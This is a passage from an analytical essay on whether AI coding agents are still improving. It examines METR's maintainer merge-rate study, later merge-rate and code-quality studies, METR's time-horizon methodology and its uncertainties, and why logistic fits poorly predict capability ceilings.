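Leverage also determines how much farther the line is from a point when that point is left out of the fit. If the line fitted to all the points misses a point by $e_i$, the line fitted without that point misses it by $e_i/(1-h_i)$. The last column of the table gives the factor $1/(1-h_i)$.

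| Model | Release date | Leverage | Growth of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.84 | 6.2 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.21 | 1.3 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.21 | 1.3 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.31 | 1.4 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.42 | 1.7 times |

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score were 10 points higher, the fitted line would rise by 8.4 points at June 2024. If the full line is off by only 2 points for that model, the line fitted without it is off by more than 12, because it extends the trend of four models released within seven months back another eight months. A constant has no slope to extrapolate. Every model has a leverage of 0.2 in that fit, so leaving one out makes the error for that model only 1.25 times as large.

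Suppose that merge rates rose in a straight line and that each model's score had a random error of 7 points. The line fitted without Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then typically miss that model's score by about 17 points, and this one miss would account for more than half of the line's expected squared error. The constant would ignore the trend, but with these five dates it would still have a smaller squared error on average if merge rates were rising by less than about 13 points a year.

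The random errors are probably larger than 7 points, because the models differ in size and developer as well as in date. With errors of 10 points, the constant would have the lower cross-validation error on average even if merge rates rose by up to 19 points a year, slightly more than the 18 implied by METR's figures. We would therefore expect roughly the same cross-validation result even if merge rates were rising quickly.

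Estimating the slope directly is more informative. An error of 7 points per model gives the slope a standard error of about 7 points a year, so a rise of 18 points a year has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 32. The interval excludes zero, but it ignores differences between models that are unrelated to their dates. The estimate also depends heavily on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which provides nearly two-thirds of the information about the slope.

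A narrower version of the claim, that progress stopped in early 2025, is harder to rule out. The slope fitted to the four models released from February 2025 onwards has a standard error of about 16 points a year. If merge rates had kept rising by 18 points a year, a standard significance test on these four models would have detected the rise only about one time in five. The flat period covers only seven months of releases, from February to September 2025. The author got to "over a year" by assuming that nothing had changed between then and March 2026.

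### Which models belong on the line

Many of the replies on Hacker News were about the choice of models. GPT-5 is the only one from OpenAI, and METR found that it wrote substantially weaker code than Anthropic's models. Because GPT-5 came out late in the series, its low merge rate pulls down the end of the line. One commenter argued that without GPT-5, the data suggest progress has slowed but not stopped. METR's frontier-only results support this. They imply that the merge rate rose by about 24 points a year, compared with 18 when GPT-5 is included.

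Dropping a point because it is low would be a poor way to find a trend. METR's rule for frontier models avoids this because it depends on benchmark scores, not on the maintainers' decisions, but it leaves only four points.

The Anthropic models aren't quite comparable either. Opus models are larger and more expensive than the Sonnet models released alongside them, so a series that runs Sonnet, Sonnet, Opus, Sonnet mixes differences in size with progress over time. One Hacker News commenter proposed comparing only the three Sonnet models. On the forum LessWrong, where Entropic Thoughts also posted the analysis, a reader suggested using only each company's flagship model. The reader also pointed out that the data stop before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many users considered a clear improvement.

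Another objection is that a merge is all or nothing, so the merge rate can hide progress on the individual requirements a change must meet. Suppose there are five independent requirements. If the agent's chance of meeting each one rises from 50% to 60%, the merge rate rises only from 3% to 8%. If that chance rises from 80% to 90%, the merge rate rises from 33% to 59%.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes give some support to this objection. METR sorted the failures by their main cause, from failing the automated tests to poor code quality alone. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its changes worked and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. Some of the remaining faults look easy to fix, such as a comment that a maintainer called "useless AI slop". The merge rate rose a lot only between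 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newer model also produced more changes that passed the tests without properly solving the problem.

METR used a single harness, the software around the models, and gave each agent one attempt, so its study cannot detect improvements in that software. Several Hacker News commenters thought that tools such as Claude Code had improved more than the models inside them. Others had noticed little change in either, and one doubted that programmers could tell Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.6 in a blind test. People's impressions of their own tools are weak evidence for or against improvement, especially when the tools and the users' skill with them change at the same time.

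The reanalysis is more cautious about newer models than its headline claim suggests. Its postscript acknowledges that there may have been a clear step up after Claude Sonnet 4.5, but notes that people had made similar claims throughout 2025 and that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully since. Entropic Thoughts' *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), the newsletter announcing the post, describes its author as a pessimist about data who treats a slight positive trend as no trend. That habit can be sensible when deciding whether to believe an exciting claim, but it becomes a bias when the exciting claim is that there is no trend.

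### Merge rates in everyday use

Later studies cover newer models and far more code, but most of them measure a different kind of merge. The largest recent comparison of models is *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026). In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of these users on GitHub before, during and after the suspension. To subtract changes that affected everyone on the same days, Hua compared them with a control group of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8.

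Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also studied 1,208 developers who switched models at one of five upgrades during 2026. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2), although the new models scored at least 5 points higher on SWE-bench Pro.

These merge rates had almost no room to rise, because the developers who switched were already getting about 94% of their pull requests merged in the week before the upgrade. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, the developers who opened them merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical wait was under half an hour. Hua's merge rate therefore mostly reflects whether developers were satisfied with their own agents' work, while METR's reflects an independent reviewer's judgment.

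Hua also found no clear gains in measures with more room to improve. About three-quarters of pull requests were merged within an hour, and that share didn't change after a model upgrade. Merged pull requests per week rose by 2.4%, but the interval runs from −4.9% to 10.2%, so a useful gain is still possible. Hua favors the explanation that developers mostly give agents work that older models could already do. If so, merge rates would stay flat however much the models improved, until developers gave agents harder tasks.

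The mix of developers and projects can also distort comparisons between models. When Hua pooled pull requests from seven days in July and August, those from Opus 4.8 had a merge rate 2.6 percentage points higher than those from Fable 5, the stronger model. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

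Differences between agents are much larger in older data. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 pull requests that agents had opened in 489 popular Python projects by November 2025. The projects merged 90% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 38% of those from Cognition's Devin. If developers switched from one agent to the other, the overall merge rate would change even if neither agent changed.

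Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that merge rates stayed fairly stable over time, but we can infer little about newer models from their method. They split the period between each project's first and last agent-written pull request into four equal parts. The final part might fall in June for one project and November for another, so the parts don't line up with model releases. The finding is closer to evidence that projects don't become more or less willing to merge agents' code as they gain experience with agents.

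A merge also doesn't prove that the code does what its author promised. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, measured 30 fixes that projects had accepted. By the study's criterion, 18 improved performance, while nine brought no significant gain or made it worse. Of the 28 fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so those tests couldn't show that the fix had worked. If reviewers are this lenient about performance, a rising merge rate could reflect more convincing pull requests as well as better ones.

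### Newer models under stricter review

Merge rates could lag behind benchmark scores if newer models solve more tasks without writing better code. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using the same harness for every model and a limit of 50 cents per task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks and the older Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 133 and its predecessor, DeepSeek R1, solved 79.

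Sun and colleagues then compared the code on tasks that both models in a pair had solved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. They scanned the code with two programs that check for faults and poor structure, and found no significant difference between the older and newer models. Most of the paired differences from one of the programs were exactly zero, which may mean that the tools aren't sensitive enough to detect what a maintainer would notice in a small bug fix.

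The merge rate is the pass rate multiplied by the share of passing changes that maintainers accept, so it rises with the pass rate even if the quality of passing changes stays the same. In METR's data, that share averages about 39%. If it had stayed there from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the number of passing changes rose from 51 to 63, the normalised merge rate would have risen by about 7 points. That is no larger than the standard error of a single model's score, so METR could easily have missed it.

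Cognition has tried to apply maintainers' standards to new models without asking maintainers to review each one's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers built from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers wrote down which faults would block a merge, and tests and language models check each change against their criteria. A change with any blocking fault scores zero.

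One task asks for a function that prints warnings and requires the program to use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so ordinary tests of the output would not have caught the fault. The maintainer counted it as blocking because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

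Claude Opus 4.8 led the June 2026 results with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. These figures can't be used to extend METR's series because the tasks are harder and the score gives partial credit for style and readability once a change has no blocking faults. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's public ranking has since moved to version 2.0, which starts another series.

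By mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, the index of its shorter publications, listed no repeat of the maintainer study with newer models. A repeat of the same size could reliably detect only a large change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two models, METR would need roughly 730 issues per model, more than SWE-bench Verified contains, if it treated the models' results as independent. Comparing the models issue by issue or covering a longer span of release dates would reduce that number.

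## Does measuring task length avoid the ceiling?

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, has no fixed maximum, unlike a pass rate. In early 2026, while the leading scores on SWE-bench Verified stayed near 81%, the longest horizon that METR had measured rose from about 5 hours to about 12. But METR's measurements are limited by its tasks, none of which took longer than about 30 hours. As horizons approached that length, they became almost as hard to interpret as a pass rate near 100%.

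### From human hours to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first version of METR's time-horizon paper, uses 170 tasks that take people between one second and about 30 hours. In a three-second task, the agent must identify which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it must fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it must write code for graphics processors so that an existing tool for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster.

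METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, as they did the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 21 tasks with no usable human time, researchers estimated the length. The professionals were new to the code they worked on. On a small set of METR's own coding tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An "eight-hour" task might therefore take a maintainer between half an hour and an hour and a half.

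Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and METR scored each attempt as a success or a failure. It fitted the logistic curve introduced earlier to each agent's results separately. The equation simplifies to

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

As before, $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. Many tasks come in families of near-duplicates, such as crosswords of different sizes, so METR gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. Once it has $h$ and $\beta$, it can calculate the horizon for any success rate $p$:

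$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a success rate of 80%, the fraction in brackets is one quarter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The 80% horizon is almost exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, so $\beta$ must be close to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the curve predicts success on 33% of two-hour tasks, 20% of four-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks.

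A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on any one task may be far from even. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes its estimates, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step brings in the calendar. METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date $d$ and fits a straight line:

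$$\ln h = a + b\,d, \qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{b}$$

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, for models released from 2019 to early 2025 (95% interval: 171 to 249 days). At that pace, a horizon of 59 minutes would grow to a little over three hours in a year. The 80% horizons were generally about a fifth as long but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 213 days.

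The slope of the trend line is more certain than any single agent's horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, they raise the horizons of all the agents that can attempt them, which shifts the line up without changing its slope much.

### How the choice of tasks changes the trend

Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, using time estimates from the people who screened its tasks. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. This is probably because the screeners underestimated the easiest tasks by more than the hard ones, which makes weak agents' horizons appear too short and growth too fast. Suppose an agent's horizon really rises from 20 to 80 minutes, but the 20-minute tasks are labelled as taking 10. Two doublings then look like three, so a doubling time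 of 104 days looks like 69.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Doubling times for recent models became shorter.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
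| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly tests the new tasks, because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other two rows, the change comes mainly from new estimates for the same models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new figure of 131 days is still within the original suite's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, and growth is faster in more recent periods on both suites.

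The long tasks are the weakest part of this evidence. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Thomas Kwa of METR acknowledged in January 2026 that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. For example, a rise from 1 to 16 hours is four doublings. If the long tasks take half as long as METR estimated, the rise is from 1 to 8 hours, which is three doublings, and a doubling time of 90 days becomes 120.

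### Does the scale create the exponential?

The same results look far less dramatic as raw scores (the share of METR's tasks each agent completes). A commenter on the forum LessWrong compared three models from 2025, shown here with METR's estimates of their horizons.

| Agent | Raw score | Horizon, original suite | Horizon, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66% | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
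| GPT-5 | 70% | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

A gain of nine percentage points roughly triples the horizon. The commenter suggested that people who think AI progress is disappointing could have used a chart of the raw scores to support their view.

The comment appeared under *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a post by the user shash42 that makes a stronger version of the objection. In it, shash42 reconstructed the horizons from each agent's overall score and the list of task lengths, without checking which tasks the agent had solved. The exponential trend reappeared even when every agent's curve had the same steepness, and shash42 concluded that the trend follows almost automatically from assuming a logistic curve.

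A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that other curves produce the same trend. The employee attributed the exponential to task lengths being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale while raw scores have risen at a fairly steady rate.

We can check this with some arithmetic. There are 16.7 doublings between one second and 30 hours. Suppose that a suite has equally many tasks in each doubling, and that an agent solves everything shorter than its horizon. Its raw score $S$, as a fraction, and its horizon are then related by

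$$S = \frac{\log_2(h/t_{\min})}{16.7}, \qquad h = t_{\min}\,2^{16.7\,S}$$

where $t_{\min}$ is one second. Each doubling of the horizon adds 6 percentage points, so a gain of 9 points multiplies the horizon by 2.8. The estimates in the table rise by factors of 3.1 and 2.6, close to what this simplified suite predicts.

The objection is therefore right that the conversion from scores to horizons is exponential by design, but growth over time didn't have to be exponential. If raw scores had stopped rising in 2025, horizons would have stopped rising too. If horizons had grown by a fixed number of hours each year, each extra point of raw score would have taken longer to gain than the last. Either was possible, so the steady rise in raw scores is evidence about the agents' progress.

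One of the suite's builders also defended the logarithmic scale in the discussion under *How to game the METR plot*. The builder argued that a more complex task usually consists of several simpler ones, as buying groceries consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving home, so each step up in complexity multiplies the time a person needs. This is a plausible reason to count in doublings, but it doesn't show that every doubling is equally hard for an agent.

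Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the agents' results and used a flexible curve to relate it to the time humans take. Difficulty rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. It was therefore much easier for agents to extend their horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's, mainly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

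However, this barely affects the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each agent's estimated ability before converting it into hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's straight line therefore represents both exponential growth in hours and steady growth in ability, measured in log-odds.

### Is there a right vertical axis?

To say that progress in general capability has slowed, we would need a scale on which equal steps represent equal improvements. Temperature and running speed have such scales, but intellectual ability doesn't seem to. As the LessWrong commenter pointed out, an IQ of zero wouldn't mean no intelligence, and a chess player with twice another's rating isn't twice as good at chess.

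Measuring progress in hours leads to odd conclusions, even though hours look like a more natural unit than doublings. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 one of about 12, so the gain of about 7 hours between these two releases would be larger than all the progress from the first computer program to Opus 4.5. That same gain is a little more than one doubling, and many doublings came before it.

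The builder of METR's suite doubted that an agent with twice the horizon would feel twice as good to use. A programmer would have to intervene half as often, but each intervention would take longer because they would have more unfamiliar code to understand. The builder guessed that doubling the horizon might speed up work on long tasks by only about 1.2 times.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a follow-up study, METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Even within software, agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with unclear goals or changing conditions. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for 16 such features and found that each one lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. On tasks under an hour, though, success rates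 rose by about 40 points between early 2023 and early 2025 for both the messier half and the tidier half. This is some evidence that the trend extends beyond tidy tasks, but METR's messiest task had only 8 of the 16 features.

The lack of a single correct scale matters much less for claims that progress has stalled than for claims that it has slowed. A change of scale that preserves order can't turn no gain into a gain, so if time horizons stopped rising, their logarithms would too. However, a measurement that has reached its ceiling can stop rising while the agents keep improving.

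### When agents outgrow the tasks

METR's 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. An agent that fails most of the long tasks has results on both sides of that length, but one that succeeds on most of them has few or none beyond it, so the estimate depends on how steeply the curve falls. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is 24 hours if the slope $\beta$ is 1, and 36 hours if $\beta$ is 0.5.

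The uncertainty grew as agents approached the end of the enlarged suite.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which describes the benchmark as nearly saturated. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra already felt that forecast was much too conservative, but did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

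In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much such estimates depend on its modelling choices, including a mistake it had just corrected. Its software had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too flat. This affected the strongest agents most. If an agent solves 80% of one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 4 hours with a $\beta$ of 1 and 5.7 hours with a $\beta$ of 0.8. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

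Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on such tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts ten times as heavily against a curve as a failure on a task at 50%. The best-fitting curve is therefore flatter and crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Its 80% horizon did rise, almost doubling to over two hours.

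METR then tried 11 other ways of fitting the success rates. The reasonable ones gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and most were below the published figure. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the agents' results on it. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all agents predicted best. METR's figures imply that this curve gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian, using different weights and scoring rules, also found that a shared steepness predicted better than METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures.

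A handful of tasks had an even larger effect. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so an agent might have encountered them in training. Leaving these out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks of about eight hours each. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects the gap mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, so the lower figure isn't necessarily the fairer one.

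The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest labelled lengths are more likely to be overestimates, because a task can be labelled as long through error as well as real difficulty. This inflates the horizons of the strongest agents.

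To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by 36%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A simpler check, which counted every task over eight hours as exactly eight hours long, lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
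|---|---|
| Published method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 hours |
| Same steepness for every agent | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for errors in task length | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these estimates are within the published 95% interval, though the last is at its lower edge. Most of the alternatives give lower figures, including the curve that predicts best, so 8 hours seems a better central estimate than 12. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices.

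Even an error this large changes the long-run trend only slightly. Going from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes to the higher estimate for Opus 4.6, 12 hours, takes 7.7 doublings. Going to the lower estimate, 7 hours 11 minutes, takes 6.9. Using the lower estimate therefore lengthens the doubling time between the two models by about a tenth. The same error matters far more over a few months. At a doubling time of 131 days, the gap between the two estimates equals about three months of progress, which could make a recent acceleration appear or disappear.

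*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after including the uncertainty in human times and counting people's failed attempts. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time stays the same if an error multiplies every task's length by the same factor, but not if the error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible source of that second kind of error. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the hard tasks would look too short, and growth would look too slow.

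Claude Mythos Preview came closest to the limit of the suite. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of the model to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and the upper end of the model's interval, 55 hours, is longer than any of them.

At this level, even a doubling would be hard to detect. If $\beta$ is 1, an agent with a true horizon of 100 hours would succeed on 86% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a true horizon of 200 hours would succeed on 93%. On five such tasks, they would average 4.3 and 4.6 successes. If horizons measured on this suite had levelled off after Mythos Preview, we would have learned little about whether agents had stopped improving.

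Unlike a saturated pass rate, however, a time horizon can extend to harder tasks without a change of unit. METR can add tasks that take people 50 or 100 hours and keep the old results on the same chart. But long tasks are expensive to build and time, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' capabilities are getting harder to measure. Very long tasks may also be a different kind of work, because projects that take people months usually involve collaboration, while METR's tasks are self-contained.

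Nguyen and Fithian add that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising with the logarithm of human time on longer tasks. If 100-hour tasks are barely harder for agents than 30-hour ones, horizons will rise quickly through that range. If they are much harder, horizons will seem to stall, even if the agents' underlying ability is rising as steadily as before.

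## What does a logistic fit predict, and can its ceiling be trusted?

Unlike an exponential, a logistic curve fitted to time horizons forecasts when growth will slow and where it will stop. But the fit has to estimate a ceiling, and data from far below the ceiling barely constrain that estimate. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. Their curve implies that horizons will never exceed about three and a half hours. Eleven days after the date on their paper, METR published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which it corrected in March to about 12 hours.

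### What each parameter forecasts

For a time horizon $h$ at date $t$, the logistic curve introduced earlier becomes

$$h(t) = \frac{C}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

The ceiling $C$ is now the limit that agents' horizon approaches, and the inflection point $t_0$ is the date when the horizon reaches half of it. The steepness $k$ sets both the early pace and the length of the slowdown. Far below the ceiling, the horizon doubles every $\ln 2 / k$. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 6.3 of those doubling times, or about 25 months if the horizon at first doubles every four months.

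The relative growth rate at any moment is

$$\frac{1}{h}\frac{dh}{dt} = k\left(1 - \frac{h}{C}\right)$$

so the doubling time lengthens from the start. A doubling time of four months becomes 4.4 months at 10% of the ceiling, 8 months at half the ceiling and 40 months at 90%. Someone who counts doublings would therefore say that progress slows all along the curve, while someone who counts hours would say that it speeds up until $t_0$.

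A logistic fit that puts the inflection point in the past implies that the horizon will never double again from today's fitted level. The curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point and rises afterward, so today's fitted level must be more than half the ceiling. By late 2025, the longest horizon METR had measured had doubled about 12 times since 2019.

### Why early data leave the ceiling open

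The curve is easier to understand upside down. Taking reciprocals gives

$$\frac{1}{h(t)} = \frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{E(t)}, \qquad E(t) = C e^{-k t_0}\, e^{kt}$$

Here $E$ is the exponential that the curve follows at first. While $E$ is far below $C$, the term $1/C$ is negligible, and we can estimate only $k$ and the product $Ce^{-kt_0}$ from the data. Many pairs of ceiling and inflection point give the same product. If we make the ceiling 100 times higher and move the inflection point later by $\ln(100)/k$, the early part of the curve stays the same. With a four-month doubling time, that shift is about 27 months.

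The table compares two such curves, with ceilings of 10 and 1,000 hours. Their inflection points come at months 27 and 53.

| Month | Pure exponential | Ceiling of 10 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 5.9 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| 8 | 24 minutes | 23 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 16 | 1.6 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 6.4 hours | 3.9 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 32 | 26 hours | 7.2 hours | 25 hours |
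| 40 | 102 hours | 9.1 hours | 93 hours |

At month 16, the logistic and exponential curves differ by about 14%. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from 2 to 8 hours around an estimate of 3.6, so no single measurement could distinguish them. Even at the logistic curve's inflection point, the exponential is only twice as high, and one disappointing release could produce the same gap. The difference becomes clear when the logistic curve reaches around 80% of its ceiling, where the exponential is five times higher. That happens two early doubling times after the inflection point, or eight months in this example. A logistic fit is therefore much better at confirming a slowdown that is well under way than at detecting one early.

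We can also work out how much small errors matter. Three measurements at equal intervals determine a logistic curve exactly. If $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are their reciprocals, the ceiling is given by

$$\frac{1}{C} = \frac{z_1 z_3 - z_2^2}{z_1 + z_3 - 2z_2}$$

If the first two horizons are 50 and 100 minutes, a third horizon of 160 minutes implies a ceiling of 250 minutes, 180 implies 500, and 190 implies 1,000. At 200 minutes, the three points lie on an exponential, which has no ceiling. Raising the third horizon from 180 to 190 minutes, an increase of less than 6%, therefore doubles the predicted ceiling. Having 15 points instead of three helps less than one might expect, because most of them lie far down the curve and carry almost no information about the ceiling $C$.

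METR doesn't fit logistic curves to its own data, partly because small differences in the data can yield "wildly different asymptotes" when only the left side of the curve is available. A logistic curve with a very high ceiling is almost identical to an exponential over the measured range, so it must fit about as well, but we can't use the fit to locate the ceiling. METR's other objection, that the logistic is a poor fit because METR has seen no sign of slowing, is therefore not quite right.

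The problem largely disappears when something other than the curve fixes the ceiling, as the size of the population does for an epidemic.

### Benchmark scores that passed their fitted ceilings

A fitted ceiling can be too low even on a scale with a known maximum. The proposer of the symmetry test for pass rates fitted curves with free ceilings to four rankings, and all four levelled off below 80%. The fits were meant to estimate the share of tasks that no agent could solve, but the proposer thought it more likely that a slowdown had made the fitted ceilings too low.

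SWE-bench Verified, the one benchmark the proposer discussed by name, shows how this can happen. GPT-4o scored 33.2% in August 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% about half a year later, and the leading score was 74.9% in August 2025. The formula for three equally spaced points gives a ceiling of 78.7%, but half a year later the leading score was 80.9%. Replacing the oldest point with this one raises the ceiling to 84.8%, but Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% two months later.

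The middle score is the main reason the first ceiling is unreliable. Replacing it with the 70.2% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in a different harness lowers the ceiling to 75.2%. If the middle score had been 55%, the ceiling would have been 99.3%. A change of about 15 points in one score therefore moves the ceiling by about 24 points, which is almost the whole plausible range.

Progress really had slowed, since the gains up to February 2026 had shrunk even in log-odds. The proposer was right to read the low ceilings as a sign of slowing and not as a measure of faulty tasks. But the slowdown was temporary, and a logistic curve can't represent that because once it starts to flatten, it keeps flattening.

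### The fit to METR's time horizons

Ge and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's horizons, which have no known maximum. They used 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and chose the curve's three parameters to minimise the mean squared error in minutes. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025. This contradicted Kwa and colleagues, who, according to Ge and colleagues, had tried a logistic curve in an appendix and found its inflection point far in the future.

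The date also determines the ceiling, which is twice the horizon on that date. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts, lists METR's estimates for the models around that time. The 50% horizon was 92 minutes for o3, released in April, 110 for Grok 4 in July and 137 for GPT-5 in August. The horizon in early June was therefore about 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling near 200 minutes.

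Refitting the curve to METR's original estimates for the same 15 models gives a ceiling of about 205 minutes, an early doubling time of 88 days, and almost the same error as in the paper. On this curve, no agent's horizon would ever exceed that ceiling, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max had already reached 79% of it, at 162 minutes.

Ge and colleagues compared this curve with METR's exponential and with three versions of a more complex model they propose. The last column shows the typical error in minutes, calculated as the square root of the average squared error.

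| Curve | Average squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 27.37 | 5.2 minutes |
| Two-part model, logistic | 203.69 | 14.3 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18.4 minutes |
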